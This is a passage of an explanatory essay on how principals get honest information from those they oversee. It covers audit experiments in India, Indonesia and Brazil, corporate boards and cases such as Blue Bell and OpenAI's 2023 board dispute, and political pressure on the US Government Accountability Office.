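Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know their readings could be checked. The table shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

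| Share of readings within the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the backcheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system thus removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. These figures are shares of readings, not of plants, because the researchers compared about seven pollutants at each plant.

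Auditors under the old system seem to have made up many of their numbers, rather than adjusting real ones. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the backchecks. The backchecks found many more violations than the auditors had reported, but also more very clean readings. Writing down a figure slightly below the limit was apparently cheaper than measuring, even at plants that met the limit. The bunching was smaller under the new system, where 39 percent of the auditors' readings for particles fell in that range, compared with 14 percent of the backchecks.

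Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of the 34 in the second year). The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system, so the difference was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system had reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), mostly in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been chance.

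The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of which stayed above the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70 percent of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Plants seem to have responded to the penalties they expected, so honest audits would probably have done much less under a regulator that never punished anybody.

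The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme values lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers think the high readings are genuine, since those plants also had bad records at other times.

The experiment does not show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced the parts together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If auditors got higher pay but nobody checked their work, they could take the money without doing better audits. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors without enough money to take the measurements.

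The bonus started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of that second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The bonus may have caused this jump, but the researchers did not assign its timing at random, and something else could have changed that year. They can rule out that auditors became more honest simply because they were richer, since a firm working under both systems had the extra income when it audited plants under either one.

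Both systems also missed many plants. Each year, between a quarter and a third of the plants filed no audit report, and the dirtiest plants had the strongest incentive not to file. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results cover only two years and that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

Inspecting plants more often did not work as well. In a separate part of the project, described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), retired staff of the regulator made extra visits to randomly chosen plants, roughly doubling inspections from two to four a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers' preliminary explanation was that an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*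 (2018), a later paper by the same researchers, attributes the result to poor targeting. The regulator's inspectors already had a good idea of where the worst polluters were, and the additional random visits found fewer extreme violators.

### What a certain audit did in Indonesian villages

In Gujarat, plants had little reason to change until the researchers made the auditors honest. An experiment in Indonesia started with a government audit agency that already worked reasonably well and tested how people behave when they know an audit is coming.

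Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The national government typically gave each village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. A village project normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. After the villages had won their grants but before they started building, Olken arranged for a random group of them to learn that an audit was certain.

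To measure how much money had gone missing, Olken had engineers dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He then subtracted this estimate of the road's true cost from what the village said it had spent. Some material is lost even when nobody steals, such as sand that blows off trucks, so he also had four short test roads built, where he knew there had been no theft, to measure the normal loss.

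About 28 percent of the spending on the road was missing in villages with the usual small chance of an audit, compared with about 19 percent in villages where an audit was certain. Olken's other estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points, and some are not statistically significant. He settles on about 8 points, or roughly 30 percent of the missing money. Almost all of the theft was in quantities. Villages reported the right price for a load of rock but claimed more loads than they had used, presumably because an auditor can check the price of rock much more easily than the amount in a finished road.

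Fear of the audit seems to have reduced missing spending. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits began, and missing spending was no lower in villages that auditors had already visited during construction than in those not yet visited. Village officials rarely faced prosecution, but the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. The audits also had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6 percent.

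Officials who knew an audit was coming still could not account for almost a fifth of the money. The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of the villages, but the problem was usually procedural, such as a ledger kept incorrectly or a purchase made without proper bids. Such findings are embarrassing but don't prove theft. The auditors do not appear to have taken bribes to look away, at least in general, because villages with better marks for administration also had less money missing.

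Olken also tried giving villagers more control. In some villages he distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others he added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent and reduced the theft of wages, but neither method significantly reduced the total amount missing. Olken suspects that people came to protect their own pay and left it to others to check on materials such as gravel.

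### Brazil's lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery. Journalists and political parties can watch the draw, which makes it hard to accuse the government of targeting opponents. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends about ten days in each municipality, examining accounts, inspecting construction and asking residents about problems. Its report goes to federal prosecutors and the local legislature, and the comptroller publishes a summary. The municipality's voters are also principals, and the audit gives them an independent channel of information.

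The lottery let Ferraz and Finan compare 205 municipalities audited before the October 2004 election with 168 audited afterwards. All had first-term mayors who could run again. Ferraz and Finan used the audit reports to count violations involving procurement fraud, diversion of funds or inflated bills.

On average, the audits had no clear effect on re-election. Re-election rates were 3.6 percentage points lower where voters had the report in time, a difference well within what chance could produce. The abstract of the 2007 working paper had reported a reduction of about 20 percent in a mayor's chance of re-election, and people may still quote that figure.

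The average combines different effects for good and bad reports. Where auditors found two violations, releasing the report before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points, from around 40 percent. With three violations, the reduction was almost 14 points. Where auditors found no corruption and the town had a local radio station, the report raised the mayor's chances by 17 points. Ferraz and Finan conclude that voters already assumed some corruption and punished only mayors who were worse than expected.

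This is plausible, but only the date of the audit was random, not the mayor's level of corruption or whether the town had a radio station. Towns that differ in these ways may differ in others too. The researchers tested other characteristics, such as education and political competition, and their estimates hardly changed.

Later experiments cast doubt on how far informing voters works elsewhere. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) reports coordinated randomized trials in several developing countries, which found no overall effect on how people voted. In the Brazilian trial, Boas, Hidalgo and Melo told voters in Pernambuco when the state's audit court had rejected their mayor's accounts. In a survey, voters said they would punish a hypothetical mayor for this, but the real news had no measurable effect on their votes. A leaflet from researchers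 may have less effect than a scandal that the local radio station and the mayor's opponents repeat for weeks.

Audits can also change mayors' conduct without changing any votes. The lottery sometimes drew the same municipality twice, which let *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compare places that had already been audited with places that had not. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made subsequent legal action 20 percent more likely. In the paper's model, most of the reduction comes from officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. So the Brazilian audits seem to have worked through both voters and courts, but the courts probably did more to change conduct.

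### Small samples, late reports and substitutes

Because auditing everything is expensive, most audit offices examine only a sample. Sampling can still deter misconduct if people know the risk is real. In *Crushing Corruption* (Conner 2007), Olken suggests that a letter warning of a 20 percent chance of an audit would make officials more accountable. He had not tested this, but a later experiment in Brazil tested something similar. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig 2018) reports that raising a municipality's yearly risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of irregular procurement processes by about 15 points. The quality of local health care did not improve, however, so following procurement rules does not necessarily lead to better services.

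An audit published after the money is gone comes too late to prevent the loss, although the principal may still be able to punish someone. In Brazil, reports released after October 2004 came too late for people voting that month. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found that municipal corruption in Puerto Rico was considerably lower where an audit came out before an election. Mayors of those municipalities won re-election more often, but corruption there was no lower than elsewhere in later audits, which suggests that some mayors had behaved well only long enough to get a good report.

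Officials can also switch to something auditors do not examine. The Indonesian auditors checked the books and the road but not who got the jobs. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of the project head became about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. Only about 30 percent of all households had such work. Olken reads this as a substitute for stealing, though he admits that officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

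An audit can even make honest officials' conduct worse. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) studied public purchasing in Chile, where auctions involve more rules than direct contracts and so give auditors more mistakes to find. After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions and bought more through direct contracts, with less competition among suppliers.

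## How can a company's board learn what management does not tell it?

A company's outside directors, the board members who do not work for it, mostly have to rely on papers and presentations from managers, while government auditors can visit a road or a factory they have doubts about. A typical board meets about six times a year, for around a day each time. Most outside directors have other jobs, and few know the business as well as the people they oversee.

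Here the board is the principal and management is the body it oversees, although the board answers to the shareholders. For half a century the main reform was to change who sat on boards. Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, estimates that the share of independent directors on large American boards rose from about 20 percent to about 75 percent. Independent directors find it easier to act on bad news because they have no job at the company to lose, but they are also less likely to hear it.

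### The warnings at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries makes almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015, its products gave eight people listeria, a bacterial infection, and three of them died. A shareholder then sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), compares the information that reached Blue Bell's managers with the board's minutes.

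| Board meeting | What management had received | What the minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Two reports of listeria at the Oklahoma plant from an outside laboratory | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests that month, and coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of two plants and "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator |
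| September 2014 | Several of the year's ten positive listeria tests | A sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | Notice that Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | A product recall, already under way for two days | The recall |

These minutes could have been written without anyone lying, since the sanitation audit may have gone well. Laboratory results and inspection reports are verifiable evidence, and Blue Bell's managers allegedly passed on the favorable items and withheld the rest. The inspectors and the outside laboratory were already independent channels, but both reported to management, and nothing required management to share their findings with the board.

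The directors pointed out that regulators inspected the plants, that the company had safety manuals, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. A lower court accepted this as a monitoring system and dismissed the claim. Strine reversed the decision because managers at almost any company will mention operations at a board meeting. Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board. Blue Bell's board allegedly had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule about which reports it should see.

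This standard is low because directors only have to try to set up a system, and Delaware courts have dismissed many suits over systems that existed but failed. The court also had to accept the shareholder's version of events at this stage, and no trial tested that version because the parties later settled.

Better reports might not have been enough at Blue Bell, because the board had trouble standing up to its chief executive, Paul Kruse. In 2016, after the outbreak, the board voted to remove him as chairman. When Kruse threatened to resign, the board held another vote and reinstated him.

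### Advisers that management does not choose

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave boards their own sources of information. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed on a US stock exchange to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, so management no longer picks the firm that checks its accounts. The committee must also give employees a confidential way to report accounting problems. It may hire its own lawyers and other advisers when it thinks it needs them, and the company must pay whatever the committee considers appropriate.

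This takes control of appointments and funding away from management. But the law mainly covers accounting, and Blue Bell was not a listed company. Even if it had been listed, an audit committee could have used all of these powers without seeing a listeria test result.

Internal auditors can look at more than the accounts, and they work in the company all year. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, and the audit committee must meet the internal auditors separately from management. Under the profession's standards, the head of internal audit reports to the board on the audit work and usually to a senior executive on administrative matters. Even if the committee also controls the head's appointment and pay, the audit staff may hope to be promoted by the managers they are auditing.

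A board can also set up a *special committee* for one matter in which managers or a controlling owner have a personal stake, such as a management buyout, a merger with the parent company, a shareholder lawsuit against directors, or an investigation of misconduct. The committee chooses its own law firm and, for a deal, its own bankers. The full board usually decides who sits on the committee and what it may do, so a weak board can create a weak committee. The committee's bankers may also have a stake in the outcome, because a common fee arrangement pays them much more if the deal closes.

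All of these advisers need records and people to talk to, and management can make both hard to get. An extreme case is Market Basket, a family-owned New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster 2026), a Delaware judge's post-trial ruling, describes how the chain's chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, treated directors whom his sisters, the majority owners, had put on the board. He was the only manager who attended board meetings. He refused to give the new directors his cell phone number and did not want them at headquarters. The corporate secretary was his personal lawyer. When he told the board that his son or daughter would succeed him, two of the directors asked for presentations from them, and he refused.

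The two directors also wanted to hear from one or two of Demoulas's lieutenants at each meeting. One of them wrote that if the board did not "hear from anyone else," they would have to ask what it was for. In 2025, the three outside directors, by then a majority, heard rumors that those lieutenants were planning an employee walkout. A walkout and customer boycott had nearly bankrupted the chain in 2014, after an earlier board fired Demoulas. The directors suspended him and key members of his team while a law firm investigated. The investigation did not clear him, and after mediation failed, they dismissed him. Laster upheld the dismissal even though he found that Demoulas had run the stores well.

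### Should independent directors keep their own lawyer?

A company's general counsel, its chief lawyer, represents the company, but the chief executive usually hired her and works with her every day, which puts her in a difficult position when the board wants advice about him. Independent directors had occasionally hired separate lawyers since the 1970s, mostly for special committees and investigations. Hazard and Rock (2004) predicted in *A New Player in the Boardroom* that Sarbanes-Oxley and the new exchange rules would make this arrangement permanent, especially for audit committees. A lawyer who has followed the company for years could tell directors what to ask before a crisis, while one hired during a crisis has to start with whatever management gives him.

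A year earlier, an American Bar Association task force had taken the opposite view. It wrote, as quoted in the Daily Journal, that separate counsel for the board "generally would not be desirable." Besides the added cost, the task force argued, the arrangement would split the board and management into "two separately counseled factions," which might then talk less openly and weaken the board's oversight. E. Norman Veasey, who had just stepped down as Delaware's chief justice, replied to Hazard and Rock in 2004 in the journal that had published their article. In *Separate and Continuing Counsel for Independent Directors*, he rejected the idea as a general practice but did not object to hiring a lawyer when a particular matter calls for one.

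Much of this disagreement is about whether managers would volunteer less if the directors had their own lawyer. Tapestry Networks' *The general counsel's relationship with the lead director and the board* (2013), which records a meeting of senior outside directors and general counsel, cautions boards against appointing a special committee or hiring their own counsel lightly, because doing so can increase friction. Hiring a lawyer was evidently still unusual nine years after the prediction. But some of that friction probably arises because the step is unusual, since managers may see it as an accusation. A permanent lawyer would provoke them less, so the risk of friction is a weaker argument against permanent counsel than it looks.

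A more basic limitation is that most of what a board fails to hear is not about the law. A lawyer at Blue Bell could have told the directors that they needed a reporting system, but someone would still have had to read the laboratory results.

### A staff for the board

*Captured Boards* (Nili and Kastiel, 2017) proposes a "board suite," a permanent function whose staff would review material for the directors and reduce their dependence on management for information. Independent directors often lack the time, resources and industry knowledge to digest what modern boards have to evaluate, according to MFDF's summary of the argument, *Paper Explores Use of "Super Directors" to Improve Board Access to Information* (2017). But when an activist hedge fund wins a board seat, its director can draw on the fund's own analysts, who have already studied the company in detail.

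A board staff would do for directors, on a smaller scale, what the Congressional Budget Office does for Congress. Its analysts would stay for years and could compare management's figures with those of competitors, suppliers and regulators. The directors would have to hire the analysts and set their pay, and ideally the analysts would not expect to move into management later. They would also need a right to the company's records, which is harder to arrange than their salaries. But busy directors might come to rely on their staff as heavily as they now rely on management. The staff would cost little relative to a very large company's budget, but may not be worth the money for a small company.

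### A stricter board may hear less

The strongest objection to all of these remedies comes from *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, a 2007 paper by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira. In their model, the board advises and monitors the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for the board to interfere. A more independent board interferes more, so he may tell it less. Shareholders can then be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

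As a made-up example, suppose a chief executive knows that a project is in trouble. The board's advice would be worth 4 to him, and he would lose 10 if the board took the project away from him. A friendly board that learned of the trouble would take it away 20 percent of the time, so he gains 2 on average by telling the board (4 − 2). A strict board would take it away 60 percent of the time, so he would lose 2 on average by telling it (4 − 6). He therefore keeps quiet, and the strict board can't advise him or intervene.

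Suppose the board also has an independent source, which will discover the trouble with probability *q* if he says nothing. If the source discovers it, he gets no useful advice, and the strict board still takes the project away 60 percent of the time. He loses 6*q* on average by keeping quiet and still loses 2 by telling the board, so he does better to tell it if *q* is more than one-third. If the source also made the board stricter, so that it took the project away 80 percent of the time, *q* would have to be more than one-half.

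An independent source therefore answers the objection if it is likely to find, without the chief executive's help, what he would otherwise hide. At Blue Bell, the board could have asked the laboratory to send it every positive test result. Managers would have had little to gain from silence, because the directors would have seen the results anyway. An independent source helps much less with a chief executive's private doubts about an acquisition, which may not appear in any record. A board that wants to hear those doubts still has to give him a reason to share them. Adams and Ferreira also consider dividing the two jobs between separate boards, so that he can ask one for advice without supplying evidence to the other. German companies have two boards, though they divide the work somewhat differently.

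### Do independent advisers change outcomes?

Researchers have run no equivalent of the Gujarat experiment on boards. The closest evidence is from *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas. It uses rules from the early 2000s that forced some companies to add outside directors while others already had enough. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could learn about easily and got worse at companies where information was hard to get. This supports the idea that a director's independence helps little without information, but it doesn't test whether hiring advisers would supply that information.

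In *Executive Pay and "Independent" Compensation Consultants* (2010), Kevin Murphy and Tatiana Sandino studied the consultants who recommend executive pay. They expected chief executives to earn less at American companies where the consultant worked for the board rather than for management, but found that those chief executives earned more. This does not show that such consultants raise pay, because boards that already intended to pay generously may have been more eager to hire their own consultant to justify it. It does suggest that a board can hire an independent adviser even when it does not want independent advice.

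*Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* (2007), Guhan Subramanian's study of controlling shareholders who bought out minority shareholders, offers more favorable evidence on special committees. Minority shareholders did better in mergers, where a special committee could usually block the deal, than in tender offers, where the buyer could bypass the committee and appeal directly to shareholders. But controlling shareholders chose which form to use, so the deals may have differed in other ways. The committee's power to block the deal may also have mattered more than anything its lawyers and bankers told it.

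### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board gave almost no details in its announcement, but said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, has testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media and that she was used to the board not being informed about things, the Daily Journal reports. In a 2024 podcast, she said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern"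 about ChatGPT being released without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

The board got much of its evidence from two of Altman's senior colleagues. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, spent about a year gathering material and wrote a 52-page document at the board's request. The document was independent of Altman but relied heavily on records from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most of its screenshots came from her and that he had not checked some of her accounts with the other people involved.

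Both colleagues also had to deal with the consequences of the firing, after which more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Murati, who testified that Altman was at times deceptive, still wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification. Sutskever expressed regret and voted to bring him back. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to remove him, lost their seats (Fortune, 2026). *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that chief executives who seem uniquely valuable to their companies have significant power over boards, and Altman's return is a clear example.

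The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the dismissal, oversaw the review. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had found that the old board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the old board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

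Altman did not run this review, and the reviewers had far more evidence than the old board did. But the published conclusions don't settle whether the board's complaint was true, because directors can lose trust in someone who has not misled them. OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

More came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company went to trial. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. When Altman was asked in court whether business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Other testimony blamed Altman's firing on bad legal advice to the board, but *OpenAI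 Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that experts considered poor governance the more likely cause.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict concerned Musk's claims about the company's conversion, so it does not settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

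## How do overseen bodies weaken the channels that report on them?

An organization that dislikes what a channel reports can change its conduct, or it can weaken the channel. It can try to choose or remove the channel's head. It can also cut the channel's money or staff, withhold records, persuade people to ignore the findings, or pay the overseer to keep quiet. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US executive branch for Congress, has faced several of these tactics at once since 2025.

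### Choosing the head

On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland to lead GAO as comptroller general for a single fifteen-year term. Ueland was a deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose decisions GAO examines. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, calls the choice of a top OMB official unprecedented.

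The two offices had been fighting over *impoundment*, which means withholding money that Congress has told the executive to spend. A 1974 law lets the president withhold money for 45 days of session while Congress considers his request to cancel the spending. If Congress does not agree, he must release the money. GAO reports to Congress on whether the executive has followed this law, and it had found 12 violations by the Trump administration's budget office, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* (2025) lists findings on money for car chargers, preschools, disaster relief, medical research and libraries.

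In September 2026, GAO also said it was illegal for the administration to cancel $810 million through a *pocket rescission*, in which the president asks for a cancellation so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days run out.

A GAO finding does not release any money, but the comptroller general may sue for it. Morley (2025) reports in *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head* that the Supreme Court has suggested nobody else can. GAO had not sued by the time of Ueland's nomination, although members of both parties wanted it to. The law professor Jack Goldsmith (2026) points out in *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?* that these lawsuits will not happen if a comptroller general does not want them. A comptroller general could also understaff particular investigations and give congressional committees less help.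 A new head could therefore end much of the trouble GAO causes the White House without any change in the law.

### Did the commission do its job?

Since 1980, Congress has had a procedure meant to prevent this. When the post becomes vacant, the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* requires a commission of ten members of Congress to recommend at least three people to the president. The members are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's main oversight committee.

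Presidents had filled the post through this procedure in 1981, 1998 and 2010, according to Budget Counsel's *Comptroller General*. The 2010 search took a year and included interviews with 13 applicants, and the Senate confirmed Gene Dodaro without objection, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*. Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a longtime GAO employee, became acting head. The White House named no successor for more than ten months. It then nominated Ueland shortly after an election that gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, and the Senate committee held his hearing three days later.

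Accounts conflict on what the commission did in between. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee and a member of the commission, said it never met and the White House chose Ueland without consulting Congress. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator, also said it had never met. But the conservative site RedState, citing Roll Call, says the commission's six Republicans sent the White House three names: Ueland, the medical equipment executive Brian DeBusk, and the congressional aide Roland Foster. The Democrats complained that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, had given them less than 24 hours to submit names of their own.

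Both accounts may be true, since six members could have sent three names without holding a meeting. It is harder to say whether that counts as a recommendation by the commission. Dodaro and his predecessor David Walker wrote that the law requires the commission to develop its list jointly, but the statute does not use the word "jointly" or mention meetings, votes or agreement between the parties. James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, said the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law but perhaps not its entire spirit.

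The commission was always weaker than its reputation suggested. A party that controls both chambers gets six of the ten seats, because the Speaker and the president pro tempore normally belong to the majority. The minority had a say in earlier searches because the majority chose to give it one.

### What the nominee promised

At his November 19 hearing, Ueland said he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody." He promised to do the job, resist interference, and ask GAO's lawyers when he should stay out of a case. He said he had deliberately not read GAO's impoundment reports, to avoid prejudging them. In written answers, he called himself "not conversant" with the legal questions and suggested that Congress or the courts should clarify the president's powers.

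These answers are hard to reconcile with some of Ueland's earlier ones. Goldsmith notes that when the Senate was considering Ueland for his OMB post in 2025, Ueland supported Trump's position on restoring the president's power to impound funds.

Ueland's promises changed at least one vote. *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (Yücel, 2026) reports that John Curtis, a Republican senator who had called Ueland a partisan pick, said he would support him after receiving commitments that Ueland would protect GAO's independence. Curtis added that he would use any oversight authority he had to hold Ueland to his word. He would have little such authority, because short of impeachment, removing a comptroller general takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A nominee's assurance is therefore weak evidence of what he will do, since he gains a great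 deal if senators believe it and they can do little to him if it turns out to be false.

Ueland could still be a fair comptroller general. He worked for the Senate for many years, and directors of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) have been neutral despite their party backgrounds. But Congress picked those directors itself, and none of them came straight from the office they would be checking.

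On December 1, the committee advanced Ueland by 8 votes to 7, with all Republicans in favor and all Democrats against, as FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reports. The full Senate had not voted by early December. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, refused to let his party confirm Ueland in a single vote with a group of other nominees, so Republican leaders would have to find time for a separate vote. If they do not hold one before the current Congress ends in January, the nomination lapses.

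### Removing the head

The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, but he can dismiss inspectors general, who audit federal departments from within and report to both the department's head and Congress. A 2022 law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed, case-specific reasons. On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 of them by email, effective immediately, citing only "changing priorities."

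Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were illegal but refused to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later.

This is probably right as a matter of law, but it makes the safeguard very weak. The notice period was meant to give Congress time to object, and the president lost nothing by skipping it. Two senior senators, the Republican Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, wrote to ask for the missing reasons, but Congress did not get the inspectors general reinstated. Current inspectors general know that an unwelcome report could get them fired overnight. The dismissals also made GAO more important, since Congress had fewer other sources inside the departments.

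### Cutting money and staff

Hungary created a Fiscal Council at the end of 2008, shortly after the country needed an international rescue loan. Its three members had nine-year terms, and its first chair was György Kopits, a former International Monetary Fund economist. A staff of about 30 made independent budget forecasts and estimated the cost of bills, much as CBO does.

In 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. The country's Fiscal Council criticized the new government's budget plans that autumn, and by the end of the year parliament had cut almost all of the council's funding. The staff lost their jobs, and the members' nine-year terms ended after less than two years.

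Parliament then set up a new council with the same name, made up of the head of the central bank, the head of the state audit office, and a chair appointed by the country's president. A new constitution, in force from 2012, gave this council a veto over the budget, far more formal power than CBO has ever had. But the council had almost no staff to judge whether a budget deserved a veto. The head of the audit office was a former Fidesz legislator, and in 2013 Orbán's economy minister became head of the central bank. Someone comparing fiscal councils by their legal powers could have concluded that Hungary's had grown stronger.

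Congress has treated GAO only slightly better. In 2025, House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but the final spending law kept it roughly level.

### Withholding records

In 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney led a group that wrote the administration's energy policy. Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, asked GAO to find out whom the group had met and what its work had cost. Cheney's office refused to hand over most of the records. David Walker, then comptroller general, made a formal demand, narrowed his request, and sued in February 2002. The White House had the power to block such suits but did not use it, and the suit failed anyway.

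In December 2002, the federal judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* because Walker lacked *standing*, which in American courts requires a concrete injury. Walker had lost nothing personally, and Bates thought any injury to Congress was too vague. Neither chamber had authorized the suit, and no committee had subpoenaed the records. Walker did not appeal, so no court decided in his case whether Cheney had to hand them over.

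The decision does not bind other courts, but agencies learned from it that GAO may be unable to enforce its legal right to records when Congress as a whole has not asked for them. Peters said that OMB refused to cooperate with several GAO audits while Ueland worked there. An agency that withholds records can also later criticize the auditors for missing what was in them.

### Discrediting the findings

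OMB's director, Russell Vought, has said that GAO "shouldn't exist." In May 2025 he dismissed its impoundment findings as "non-events with no consequence," according to Talking Points Memo's *Republican Attacks On GAO Escalate After Office Condemns DOGE Cuts*. After the later ruling on the $810 million, he wrote that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and based its legal views on whether a Democrat was president.

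The best evidence for the charge of bias is probably GAO's 2021 decision on President Biden, who had stopped spending money that Congress had provided for a wall on the Mexican border. GAO concluded that this was a permissible delay for planning and legal review, not an impoundment, and Republicans saw a double standard. But GAO had also ruled against the Obama administration. It found in 2014 that the Defense Department had broken the law by releasing five Guantánamo prisoners without giving Congress the required notice, and in 2015 that the Environmental Protection Agency had spent money on illegal "covert propaganda."

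Twelve findings against one administration do not show that GAO is biased, because that administration may have withheld money more often than its predecessors did. Finding out requires reading the decisions and comparing them with the law, which few legislators and hardly any voters will do. An accusation of bias therefore does some damage even if it is wrong. Vought has also argued that GAO has no authority over the executive because it belongs to Congress. GAO cannot give OMB orders, but that does not affect whether its findings are correct.

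Choosing a partisan head can also discredit a channel with the other party. In a letter to the committee, 540 former GAO employees warned that once one side regards the office's leadership as partisan, even its strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss. Half of Congress could stop believing the office's reports even if career staff kept preparing them carefully.

### Buying the overseer's silence

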